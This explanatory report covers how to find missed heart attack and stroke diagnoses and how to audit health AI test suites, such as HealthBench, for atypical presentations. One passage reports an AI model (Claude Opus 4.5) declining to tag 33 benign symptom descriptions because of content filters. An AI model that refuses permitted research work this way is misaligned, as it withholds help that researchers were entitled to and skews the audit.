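A look-back counts a missed patient only if she goes home and then returns alive, within the time limit, to a hospital whose records the researchers hold. The 78-year-old woman could be left out of the count at any of these points.

If a patient dies at home after a missed diagnosis, researchers have no hospital admission to look back from. Lin and colleagues think that such deaths are a small proportion of cases. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend adding death records where possible, and they cite an analysis of more than 10 million emergency discharges of Medicare patients that used them. About one patient in 800 died within a week of going home, though many of those deaths will have been unrelated to a missed diagnosis.

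The woman might also lose faith in the first hospital and go to another. In a study of five US health systems, 25% of emergency patients who made a return visit went to a different system. Among patients with a missed subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, 37% changed hospitals. Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest that misdiagnosed patients may be especially likely to go elsewhere. Kaiser Permanente insures the patients it treats and can track their care at outside hospitals, so Sharp and colleagues probably lost fewer of these patients than a single-hospital study would.

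Choosing which symptoms to count is a more serious problem when looking for atypical cases. If the first doctor recorded gastroenteritis, the woman would not be among the 574 probable misses, because that count covers only chest pain and breathlessness. In nine US states in 2007, emergency departments sent home 1,427 patients in the week before their admission for a heart attack. About 45% left with a diagnosis of nonspecific chest pain, 9% with lower respiratory disease and 7% with abdominal pain. An analyst who counts only heart-related diagnoses leaves out the last two groups.

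At Kaiser Permanente, about 2,300 of the 2,874 earlier visits were not among the probable misses. Most were presumably coincidental, but they would include any visit where a doctor mistook a heart attack for indigestion or a chest infection. An evaluator with access to such records should read the charts from these visits first, starting with the visits closest to the admission.

Patients who recover at home without treatment don't enter the count either, and patients who are never tested don't receive the diagnosis that would start the search. SPADE measures harm that follows an error, so it will always find fewer errors than doctors make. Liberman and Newman-Toker give the example of minor strokes and transient ischaemic attacks. Fewer than 20% of these patients have a major stroke within 90 days, so there are probably at least five missed diagnoses for every major stroke that follows one.

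The method also needs many patients. Liberman and Newman-Toker advise analysing at least 50 to 100 harmful outcomes. At the rate Sharp and colleagues found, a hospital that admits 500 heart attack patients a year would identify six or seven probable misses annually and need at least seven years to reach 50.

### Narrow and broad counts compared

*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) gives a broad and a narrow estimate of missed strokes, both based on 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. In 12.7% of admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. The researchers called these potential misses. They counted a case as a probable miss if that diagnosis was headache or dizziness, which was true of 1.2% of admissions.

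Visits for dizziness were 2.4 times as common as expected before a stroke, and visits for headache were 1.9 times as common. These visits clustered in the few days before the stroke admission, while visits for back pain and abdominal pain, which the researchers used as controls, were spread evenly over the month. Visits with other diagnoses also clustered shortly before the stroke. Some of these were presumably missed strokes, which the 1.2% figure leaves out.

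Lin and colleagues counted every emergency department discharge, regardless of symptoms, because diseases can have atypical presentations. They then subtracted the background rate. Their data cover 302,837 Medicare admissions for ten emergencies, including heart attack and stroke. In 13,550 cases, or 4.5%, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Subtracting the 1.2% background rate left 3.2% (the figures are rounded). For stroke alone, over 30 days, they subtracted 4.0% from 9.7% and got 5.7%, which falls between the two estimates from 2014.

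| Study and disease | Earlier visits counted | Days before admission | Share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and colleagues, heart attack | Chest pain or breathlessness | 30 | 1.3% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, stroke | Headache or dizziness | 30 | 1.2% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, stroke | Any diagnosis unrelated to stroke | 30 | 12.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, stroke | Any discharge, minus background visits | 30 | 5.7% |
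| Lin and colleagues, ten emergencies | Any discharge, minus background visits | 9 | 3.2% |

The broad count with subtraction seems the best of these for estimating how many patients doctors missed, because it doesn't depend on guessing the symptoms. But more than a quarter of the 13,550 visits were probably coincidental. The researchers also left out visits on the day of admission or the day before, to avoid counting transfers between hospitals as errors. In the stroke study, the risk was highest in the first 48 hours after the patient went home, so this may have removed some real misses.

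The choice of count can also change which patients appear to be at risk. In the stroke study, probable misses made up 3.98% of admissions among people aged 18 to 44 and 0.59% among those aged 75 and over. Doctors may well be slower to suspect a stroke in a young person, but the comparison covers only headache and dizziness. If doctors more often mistake an older person's stroke for something else, such as an infection, the comparison will understate how often they miss strokes in older people.

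Missed patients are sometimes less ill than those diagnosed straight away. Among patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, 25.3% of those whom an emergency department had recently sent home died within 30 days, compared with 36.3% of those admitted at their first visit. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because doctors miss mild cases more often. Heart attack patients who had recently been sent home, however, had a higher death rate than those admitted at their first visit. Evaluators who collect only missed cases that ended badly would leave out many patients with mild symptoms, who are among the hardest to diagnose.

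### What to record for each missed case

Khan and colleagues recommend combining methods. Usually, a report, a trigger or a linked record identifies a possible case, and reviewers then use a standard chart review to confirm or reject it. The results are easier to use if cases from every source have the same format. *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls* collected cases from malpractice claims, incident reports, case conferences and specialist focus groups and recorded them all on one form, which listed the source, the first diagnosis, the correct diagnosis, and the presenting signs and symptoms.

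An evaluator also needs to know when each piece of information became available, because the AI system should receive only what the first doctor could have known. The table shows what to extract, with invented details for the 78-year-old woman.

| Part of the record | What to extract | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What was known at the first visit | Age, sex, other illnesses, symptoms in the original words, examination findings, and test results with times | Woman, 78, diabetes. Nurse at 14:10: "vomited once, short of breath, sweaty". ECG at 14:40 inconclusive |
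| What the doctor decided | Working diagnosis, tests ordered or left out, treatment, advice, and where the patient went | Gastroenteritis. No troponin test. Home with advice to drink fluids |
| What happened later | Date and place of the next contact, final diagnosis and the evidence for it, or death and its cause | Admitted to another hospital three days later. Troponin rising, blocked coronary artery on a scan |
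| How the case came to light | Source, and the reviewers' judgement on whether the first visit offered enough evidence | Linked insurance records. Both reviewers thought the symptoms justified a troponin test |

The entries for the first visit should come from notes written at the time. A cardiologist who sees the woman three days later may write that she had "three days of angina", although nobody used that word when she first came in. If the evaluator copies the phrase into the test case, the AI system gets a strong hint that the first doctor didn't have.

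## Checking which presentations a test set lacks

An evaluator who has a set of missed cases will want to check whether a test suite already contains similar patients. The label "no chest pain" is too broad for this check. It covers both a man gasping for breath and a woman whose only complaint is an odd feeling in her throat, and most doctors would suspect a heart attack much sooner in the man.

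### Four kinds of feature

Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers on atypical presentations and diagnostic error in adults. They turned the definitions in those papers into a scheme called PSUC, named after four kinds of feature:

- Primary features are the classic ones that textbooks always list, such as chest pain in a heart attack.
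- Suggestive features are not classic but can make a doctor think of the disease. Acute pulmonary oedema, a sudden build-up of fluid in the lungs, suggests a heart attack in this way.
- Uncommon features occur in the disease, and doctors know that they do, but few patients have them. Dizziness in multiple sclerosis is an example.
- Chameleon features are not classic for the patient's disease and are primary features of a different one. A sudden change in mental state can be a chameleon feature of a stroke.

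A case can have or lack each of the four kinds of feature, which gives 16 combinations. Harada and colleagues consider four of these combinations to have a high risk of error, and all four lack primary features.

| Pattern | Features present | Example from the review | Studies with such a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggestive only | Acute pulmonary oedema alone, in a heart attack or unstable angina | 5 |
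| 2 | Suggestive and uncommon | New neurological symptoms in someone with known chronic lung disease, caused by lung cancer | 15 |
| 3 | Uncommon only | Throat discomfort alone, in a heart attack or unstable angina | 8 |
| 4 | Uncommon and chameleon | Psychiatric symptoms alone, in a stroke | 1 |

The last column shows how often researchers defined "atypical" in each way. It does not compare error rates, so a higher pattern number does not mean a more dangerous presentation. Pattern 4 is based on a single review of strokes, and Harada and colleagues say the patterns still need validation.

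Coding cases by hand is quick once the disease is known. The next table shows the coding for five invented patients who all had heart attacks.

| Patient | Primary | Suggestive | Uncommon | Chameleon | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 58. Pressure behind the breastbone, sweating | Pressure | Sweating | None | None | Typical |
| Man, 70. Suddenly very breathless, fluid in the lungs, no pain | None | Fluid in the lungs, breathlessness | None | None | 1 |
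| Woman, 78, with diabetes. Short of breath, sweating, vomited once, no pain | None | Breathlessness, sweating | Vomiting | None | 2 |
| Woman, 49. Throat discomfort and nothing else | None | None | Throat discomfort | None | 3 |
| Man, 83. Felt faint, newly confused | None | None | Faintness | Confusion | 4 |

Another rater could reasonably code the 78-year-old woman differently. Vomiting is a primary feature of gastroenteritis, her doctor's diagnosis, so it could also count as a chameleon feature. She would then fit none of the four patterns. The review has a similar difficulty with the 2000 registry study by Canto and colleagues, which it places in pattern 2 even though the study defined an atypical presentation only as one without chest pain. That definition fits all four patterns. An evaluator should therefore write down which symptoms count as which kind of feature for each disease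 before coding starts, and keep a category for combinations outside the four patterns.

### Whether atypical presentations predict errors

Of the 56 papers, 31 reported an association between atypical presentations and diagnostic errors, and nine reported that patients with atypical presentations waited longer for a diagnosis. Another 14 only named atypical presentations as a contributing factor, often because doctors said so in interviews or surveys. One paper found no association. The papers may make the link look more consistent than it is, because researchers who found none may not have mentioned it. Still, some of the individual results are large. In a Hungarian autopsy study of 97 people with heart attacks, 50% of the cases doctors had missed were atypical, compared with 15% of those they had recognised.

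Harada and colleagues also summarise Watanabe and colleagues' 2025 study of 321 Japanese patients admitted to hospital straight from a first outpatient visit. The presentation was atypical in 64.1% of patients with a diagnostic error and 29.4% of those without one, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.3. The case reviewers also judged whether each presentation was atypical. A reviewer who knows that a doctor missed a heart attack may look for something odd in the symptoms to explain it, which would inflate the difference.

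An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose the disease and its symptoms in advance. In a 2025 simulation study by Liberman and colleagues, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed an atypical stroke and none misdiagnosed a typical one. Only 27 physicians took part. The study also used "atypical" to mean a stroke with mild symptoms, so the result may reflect severity as much as the kind of symptom.

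In *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay*, Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2019) dealt with hindsight in real patients by collecting typicality ratings before the discharge diagnosis. They followed 755 patients admitted from the emergency department of a Swiss university hospital to internal medicine wards. At admission, the emergency doctors rated how typical each presentation was for the diagnosis they had given. Independent raters later compared this diagnosis with the one at discharge and found a substantial discrepancy in 93 patients (12.3%). The odds of a discrepancy were 3.04 times as high when the doctor had rated the presentation "atypical" (95% interval 1.33 to 6.96). However, 250 patients had no completed questionnaire, and another method of filling in the missing answers lowered the estimate to 2.21.

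However, the rating was poor at predicting which patients would be misdiagnosed. Hautz and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Age, sex and triage category scored 0.52, and adding the typicality rating raised the score only to 0.58. A feature can triple the odds of an error and still predict errors poorly if most of them happen to patients without that feature.

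The doctors' ratings also measured something slightly different from what PSUC describes, because they compared the symptoms with the diagnosis the doctors had given, which was wrong in some patients. If a heart attack looks exactly like gastroenteritis and the doctor diagnoses gastroenteritis, they will rate the presentation as typical. The study may therefore understate the risk from chameleon features.

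A similar study at another Swiss hospital, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026), did not settle the matter. The researchers found discrepancies in 52 of 515 patients, but they dropped atypical presentation from their model because they could not estimate its effect, which happens when nearly all the patients in some answer category have the same outcome. Doctors' ratings of diagnostic difficulty predicted discrepancies, with odds 1.42 times as high for each extra point on a five-point scale, but the association was not significant when the researchers analyzed difficulty alone.

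These studies give an evaluator good reason to check that a suite contains atypical presentations. They don't support a precise estimate of how much harder such cases are, partly because the studies defined "atypical" differently, even among those of heart attacks. Harada and colleagues recommend using PSUC to group cases for analysis, but advise against using it for numeric scoring or to quantify how difficult a diagnosis is. Counting the test cases that fall into each pattern fits this advice, but giving a case two points for a chameleon feature and one for an uncommon feature does not.

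### How test cases become too tidy

A test set can lack atypical presentations even if nobody decided to leave them out. Exam writers usually start with a diagnosis and add features that point to it, because the question needs one defensible answer. A question about a heart attack will therefore tend to include chest pain. Results also depend on the kind of question. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, an evaluation of language models on a prenatal diagnosis exam, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. But on vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

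Developers may also remove cases on which experts disagree, because a case without an agreed answer is hard to score. In the earlier example of 1,000 heart attacks, 400 lacked chest pain, and doctors recognised 98% of the cases with pain and 75% of those without. If developers keep only the cases that three such doctors, working independently, all diagnose correctly, about 565 cases with pain and 169 without remain. The share without chest pain falls from 40% to 23%, even though the developers did not select cases by whether the patient had chest pain.

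Checks for realism could have the same effect. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a suite for AI agents that talk to patients, licensed clinicians rated whether the invented patient records were clinically plausible. *Medmarks* (2026) describes how HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 suite of 5,000 health conversations, was also filtered for relevance, realism and self-consistency. Such checks remove nonsense, but a heart attack whose only symptom is throat discomfort may look implausible to a clinician who has never seen one.

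Complete histories also make a case easier. A vignette often states the patient's age, illnesses, medicines, symptoms and examination findings. A real patient may mention only that she has been sick, and the adviser has to ask about her breathing. HealthBench partly avoids this weakness. One of its seven themes tests whether a model asks for missing details, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), and half of its consumer prompts have 16 words or fewer.

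### Spectrum bias and hidden stratification

Measured accuracy can be misleading when the patients in an evaluation have a different mix of severity and presentation from those in practice. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem, called spectrum bias, in diagnostic tests in 1978. A test that separates people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers may be much less accurate among patients with early disease and patients with a similar condition.

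*Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List*, a study of an AI symptom checker, found that accuracy was about 40% lower for atypical presentations than for typical ones. It also describes earlier evaluations in which symptom checkers' accuracy on the same vignettes was at least 15% higher in 2020 than in 2015, but studies that used some new vignettes found no improvement. Spectrum bias is one possible explanation for the difference, but developers may also have tuned their products to familiar cases.

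A related problem can occur even when the mix of patients is right. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) point out that a single label can cover very different cases. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, near the centre of the lung or near its edge. If a system does badly on one of these groups, the average for the whole label can hide the failure. They call this hidden stratification, and they found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

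"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to find subsets of cases on which a system performs poorly. In schema completion, people label the subsets before testing the system. In error auditing, they look for features shared by the cases the system got wrong. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar cases and looks for groups with many errors.

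Coding heart attacks by PSUC pattern is a form of schema completion, and it can find only the subsets that someone thought to label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises this objection to dividing X-rays by recorded attributes, since a system may fail on image differences that no clinical record mentions. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the information readily available to developers doesn't always match the groups in which systems fail.

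### Auditing a suite step by step

The audit below assumes that the correct diagnosis for each case is known.

1. Tag every item. For each case, record the disease, the PSUC features, the patient's age and sex, and whether the text mentions chest pain, denies it or leaves it out. To limit hindsight, one person can list the symptoms without seeing the diagnosis, and another can then look them up in the feature list written beforehand.

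2. Have a second rater tag a random sample. Neither rater should see how any AI system did on the cases. Someone who knows that a model failed on a case may be inclined to call it atypical, and the audit would then "discover" that models fail on atypical cases.

3. Tabulate the cases by pattern, age and sex together. Separate totals for each can hide a missing combination, such as women without chest pain. Age needs its own columns because diagnosis is less reliable in older people. Among patients admitted through US emergency departments, the diagnosis changed substantially in 12.5% of those over 65 and 8.3% of younger adults, according to *Diagnostic discrepancies between emergency department admissions and hospital discharges among older adults*.

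4. Compare the shares with registries. The share without chest pain was roughly 13% to 35% in the registries, which is probably an underestimate. Registries don't report PSUC patterns, so this step can check only how many cases lack the primary feature.

5. List the empty cells, along with those that contain only one or two cases.

The next table shows a possible result for the imaginary suite of 100 heart attacks, 95 of them with chest pain.

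| Presentation | Women under 55 | Women 55–74 | Women 75+ | Men under 55 | Men 55–74 | Men 75+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 6 | 17 | 8 | 14 | 38 | 12 |
| Pattern 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, no chest pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A third of these patients are women, so the suite might pass a check on sex alone. But 25 of the 30 cells without chest pain are empty, including every cell for people under 55. The five patients without pain make up a share of the suite well below the lowest share in the registries. The 78-year-old woman is the only case in pattern 2, so the result for that pattern can only be 0% or 100%.

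The raters' agreement needs care because atypical cases are rare. Suppose that each rater calls five of the 100 cases atypical but only one case is on both lists. They agree on 92 cases, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters who each chose five cases at random would agree on about 90.5% of the cases, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. An auditor should also report how many cases both raters chose, which in this example is only one of the nine that either rater called atypical.

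### An audit of six health suites

Language models can do much of the slow work of tagging thousands of test items. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to tag most of the questions in six publicly available health test suites, including HealthBench. The tags covered 16 fields, such as topic, age group, urgency and what the user wanted to know. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, independently tagged 4,967 HealthBench conversations. Its tags matched GPT-5.2's 90.0% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.77. Two physicians, who did not know which model had produced which tag, then reviewed tags for 80 questions, half of them chosen because the two models' tags differed. They judged 97% of GPT-5.2's tags reasonable.

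This procedure is sensible to copy, but the averages hide fields where agreement was weak. The models agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a question needed clarification, but with a kappa of only 0.17, almost the same as in the invented example above. Judging whether a given tag is reasonable is also easier than choosing one unprompted. Rajkomar and colleagues more cautiously estimate overall accuracy at about 90% to 92%. If 5% of cases are atypical, a tagger with that accuracy could easily produce more false tags than true ones.

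Simple keyword rules failed when Rajkomar and colleagues tried them on two suites built from wearable-device data. The rules labelled all 1,750 fitness items as involving obesity and breathing problems, so the researchers dropped the field. Claude Opus 4.5 also left 33 HealthBench items untagged because of content filters. Some were terse descriptions of symptoms, which an auditor of atypical cases would particularly want to keep.

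After removing questions from health professionals, Rajkomar and colleagues had 18,707 items. Only 861 (4.6%) explicitly concerned people aged 65 or over, and 659 of those came from the wearable-device suites and concerned sleep or fitness. In the other four suites, the share was 1.3%. Americans aged 65 and over visit doctors' offices more than three times as often per person as those aged 18 to 44. The researchers acknowledge that visits are an imperfect standard for questions people type into a chatbot, but this would not easily explain such a large difference.

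Rajkomar and colleagues use the term "standard adult" for the remaining adults. That goes too far, since the category includes people who never gave their age, some of whom could be 78. An audit should keep "under 65" and "age not stated" apart, because a model can't take into account an age it isn't given.

### What an outsider can tabulate in HealthBench

OpenAI's documentation divides HealthBench by theme, such as emergency referrals or global health, and by the aspect of behaviour that each criterion tests, such as accuracy or completeness. One subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 examples and uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated. Another, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 examples on which leading models scored below 32% when OpenAI selected the examples. An outsider can therefore see how a model does on emergency referrals as a whole, but none of these divisions separates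 heart attacks with chest pain from those without.

Because the conversations and scoring criteria are public, outsiders can add their own tags. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) used a language model to pick out 637 questions on sexual and reproductive health, and two people checked every one. This check removes irrelevant questions but can't recover relevant ones the model missed, so someone searching for atypical heart attacks should also read a sample of the rejected conversations.

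Rajkomar and colleagues have released their tagged data, which gives an outsider a head start. Among HealthBench's 3,692 consumer questions, they counted:

| Tag | Questions |
|---|---|
| Person aged 65 or over | 70 |
| Chest pain | 57 |
| Shortness of breath | 59 |
| Abdominal pain | 42 |
| Nausea and vomiting | 16 |
| Coronary artery disease | 0 |

If older people's questions had the same mix of topics as everyone else's, only about one of the 70 would concern shortness of breath. The tags don't include the patient's sex, so an outsider would have to add it.

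HealthBench may include heart attacks even though its count for coronary artery disease is zero. The tags describe what the user asks about, and a person having an unrecognised heart attack would ask about nausea or breathlessness. But it is usually impossible to tell which of those questions involve a heart attack. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own suite of Chinese clinical cases with HealthBench, notes that HealthBench's conversations are largely model-generated. Such a conversation has no real patient whose later troponin test could settle the diagnosis.

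Nobody can assign a PSUC pattern without a diagnosis. But an outsider can search for conversations in which the user doesn't mention chest pain and the physicians' criteria call for urgent care, then read them to see which could plausibly be heart attacks. This gives a rough count of relevant conversations, but it doesn't measure sensitivity for heart attacks without chest pain.

OpenAI's later suite, *HealthBench Professional*, covers questions from clinicians. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three worked on the scoring criteria for each. The suite's categories are based on use (advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research), so they don't describe how patients present either. *PatientAgentBench* comes closer to what an auditor needs because it includes a table of the patient attributes used to generate its cases, with the distribution of each.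 Developers of other suites could publish a similar table and add a row for the presentation pattern.

### Cases that are atypical for a model

Harada and colleagues describe atypicality as the gap between a doctor's mental picture of a disease and the actual patient. A language model has learned from text, including published case reports, which often describe unusual patients, so it might connect throat discomfort with a heart attack more readily than a doctor who has never met such a case. But if a patient types only "feel awful since lunch", the model might miss a heart attack that any doctor would recognise on seeing the patient grey and sweating.

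There is some evidence that models and doctors find the same cases difficult. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation*, Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to list possible diagnoses for 25 vignettes based on real patients with common diseases. Two doctors had sorted the cases into four groups, from nearly typical to markedly atypical. GPT-4's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 67%, 44%, 25% and 17% of cases, from the most typical group to the most atypical. The only heart attack, in a 55-year-old woman, was second on GPT-4's list.

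The groups had between four and nine cases, so one answer can change a percentage a lot. The paper reports 67% for the nearly typical group, but its case list shows five correct answers out of six, or 83%. The groups also contained different diseases. GPT-4 may have done badly on the most atypical group because that group included leukaemia, rectal cancer and a torn aorta, which could be harder to recognise from these vignettes for reasons other than atypical presentation. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the percentages are no guide to current models.

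A better test compares errors across patterns of the same disease. An evaluator gives the model and a group of doctors the same tagged heart attack cases, along with similar patients who did not have one, and calculates their sensitivity for each pattern. If the doctors recognise 98% of heart attacks with chest pain and 75% of those in pattern 2, their sensitivity falls by 23 percentage points. If the model recognises 96% and 93%, its sensitivity falls by only three points, so pattern 2 is atypical for the doctors but hardly for the model. The test needs patients without heart attacks because a model that sent everybody to hospital would miss no heart attacks and so show no fall in sensitivity.

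The evaluator should make the comparison within age groups where there are enough cases, since patients without chest pain are older and have more illnesses. The evaluator should also read the model's errors among the typical cases. If several of them share short messages, spelling mistakes or a misleading first sentence, the evaluator has found a group that is difficult for the model and that PSUC doesn't describe. That group needs its own tag and row in the audit table.

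HealthBench Hard allows an easier first check. An outsider could tag urgent questions from the Hard subset and the rest of HealthBench, without knowing which group each question came from, and then compare the share in each group that lack the expected symptoms. A higher share in the Hard subset would suggest that the models used to select it had trouble with the same presentations as doctors. This would be weak evidence, because a model can also lose points for poor communication or an incomplete answer even when it correctly tells the user to call an ambulance.

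## Collecting and writing the missing cases

In the imaginary suite from the audit, 25 of the 30 cells for heart attacks without chest pain were empty. An evaluator can fill a cell with a published case report, the record of a real missed case, an edited version of an existing vignette, or a simulated patient whose answers a language model writes.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Privacy | Risk that the model saw it in training |
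|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case reports | Cheap to collect, but doctors must check each one | Real patients, written up after the diagnosis and chosen for being unusual | Already public | High, unless the report is newer than the model |
| Records of missed cases | High, because of access agreements and chart review | Highest, if the notes come from the first visit | Needs careful removal of personal details | Low, if the hospital keeps the records private |
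| Edited vignettes | Moderate, mostly doctors' time | Depends on whether the edited patient is believable | No risk if the original patient is invented | The model may know the original but not the edit |
| Simulated patients | High to set up, then low for each case | Exact control over the facts, but artificial speech | No risk | Low, if the evaluator keeps the cases private |

Realism can greatly affect scores. In *SymptomAI (2026)*, the first five diagnoses from Google's Gemini included the correct one for 91.5% of 50 vignettes written to test symptom checkers, 81.6% of 301 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 72.6% of 1,228 conversations in which ordinary people described their symptoms. The people in the conversations had different diseases from the patients in the other two sets, so realism can't explain the whole difference. But a developer who tested only the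 vignettes would have expected far better results than Gemini achieved in the conversations.

### Published case reports

Doctors publish case reports because a patient was unusual, so the reports are an obvious place to look for atypical presentations. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) turned 3,562 reports from a medical journal into test questions. The reports date from 2012 to 2020 and cover rare diseases, uncommon presentations of common diseases, and unexpected responses to treatment.

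A case report normally names the diagnosis, so the researchers used a language model to remove it. Five of the 35 cleaned cases they read still contained the answer. They added a second removal step and found no leaks in another 35. But with a sample that small, up to about 8% of all the cases, or nearly 300 reports, could still contain the answer. An evaluator who needs only a few dozen cases should read every one.

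GPT-4o, the best model in the 2025 test, chose the correct diagnosis from four options in 87.9% of cases. Software had selected the wrong options by finding diagnosis codes with similar wording, and some were easy to rule out. For example, one wrong option for Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder, was an abnormality of the right eye. When GPT-4o saw only the first fifth of each report, it still chose correctly 76.8% of the time. Perets and colleagues consider this promising for early diagnosis, but GPT-4o could also get this result if the wrong options were easy to rule out or if it had memorised the reports.

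GPT-4o also wrote diagnoses in its own words, which scored 0.764 out of 1 for similarity to the correct answer. The deliberately wrong options averaged between 0.68 and 0.70 on the same measure, so the score shows little about how often GPT-4o was right. The model is several generations old, and CUPCase is now more useful as a source of cases than as a guide to what AI can do.

Only 4.27% of the cases, about 150, are in cardiology, and these cover all heart conditions. Someone looking for heart attacks without chest pain could search the medical literature directly, as Khan, Karim and colleagues did for *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial Infarction* (2023). They found 52 reports describing 56 patients, who had a median age of 55.5 and 64% of whom were men. But in the US registry that Canto and colleagues analysed in 2000, patients without chest pain had an average age of 74, and about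 half were women.

The symptoms in published case reports also differ from those in hospital records. Five of the 56 patients in the reports had earache and four had hiccups, while only seven had a cough or breathlessness. By contrast, Altstidl and colleagues found breathlessness in nearly two-thirds of the German patients they studied who had no chest discomfort. Khan, Karim and colleagues acknowledge that journals tend to publish unusual cases. A doctor therefore has little reason to write a report about an elderly woman who has a heart attack with breathlessness.

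Filling the empty cells from these reports would therefore reproduce much of the original gap. Only four of the 56 patients were women aged 75 or over, and none had breathlessness listed as a symptom. The closest match to the invented 78-year-old is a woman of 75 with tiredness, nausea and dizziness. The reports are more helpful for younger women without chest pain, who were missing from the imaginary suite. Nine of the patients were women under 55, and their symptoms included back pain, jaw pain and fainting.

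### Reports that a model has already read

A model trained on a case report may reproduce the diagnosis from memory instead of working it out. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by using only reports published in the first half of 2025, and they planned to add new cases twice a year. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its training data ended. The researchers attribute the difference to memorised cases and outdated medical knowledge. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which collects cases from online medical communities, 84% of the models tested scored significantly lower on newer cases.

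A model released in late 2026 may well have been trained on the reports that LiveClin used, so the evaluator has to compare their publication dates with each model's training cutoff. Checking new cases also takes time. Doctors spent 1,772 hours on LiveClin and approved 1,822 sets of questions, or just under an hour for each set. At $24 an hour, this cost about $42,300, though many cardiologists would charge much more.

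Even a case report newer than the model can reveal the diagnosis if the AI system can look it up. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, studied programs that diagnose rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a reference database. They scored each answer 1 if the correct disease came first, one-half if second, one-third if third, and so on. For 991 patients, the average score was 0.26 just before the database began citing the patient's own case report and 0.84 afterwards. Adding unrelated papers made almost no difference.

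When the researchers removed every entry that cited the patient's report, the score fell to 0.05. The drop probably exaggerates how much the programs relied on the report, because removing those entries also deleted facts that other publications supported. The programs were not language models, but a chatbot with web search could find a published case just as easily. An evaluator who uses case reports should turn search off or block the original article.

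### Records of real patients

The record of a missed case avoids most of these problems if the evaluator uses only the notes from the first visit. Those notes show the information the doctor had, and nobody selected the case because it was interesting enough to publish. The main difficulty is finding such records. In the Veterans Affairs study of missed strokes, reviewers confirmed a missed opportunity in just under half of the dizziness records. At that rate, an evaluator would have to read about 105 records to find 50 with a missed opportunity.

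Hospitals can supply patients' own accounts in large numbers. *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* describes a model that uses only patients' narratives and vital signs. The developers tested the model on 16,428 past cases and 512 new ones. An evaluator would still have to count how many of the heart attacks lacked chest pain before using the collection to test atypical presentations.

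Replacing exact dates with approximate ones makes patients harder to identify, but it can hide the order of events, which is essential in a missed case. When Ahmed and colleagues rounded times to the week in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of US hospital records, they could no longer tell which of two diagnoses came first in 83.3% of the pairs they examined. The evaluator can preserve the order by replacing dates with the time since the first visit, such as "day 3, 09:10".

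In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same database to build a test of rare disease diagnosis. They had a language model search the notes of 1,000 sampled patients, and it found 223 with a possible rare disease. Four medical students checked each mention, which left 145 patients. The researchers then gave five openly available models each patient's symptoms and other findings and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, named 40.1% of the 192 diseases, and its success rate by patient was 35.2%.

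The lists averaged 128 findings per patient, many more than in earlier rare-disease tests, which makes the cases less tidy. But the findings came from discharge summaries. Doctors write these at the end of a hospital stay, so the summaries can include test results that nobody had when the patient arrived. MIMIC-RD therefore can't show whether a model would have recognised the disease at the first visit.

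### Rare conditions and unusual presentations of common ones

Cases of rare diseases are also a poor substitute for cases of common diseases that present unusually. A doctor may miss a rare disease because they have never seen it or know little about it. Every emergency doctor knows about heart attacks, but they may suspect something else if the patient is vomiting. An AI system that has learned about thousands of rare diseases could still miss that heart attack and send the patient home.

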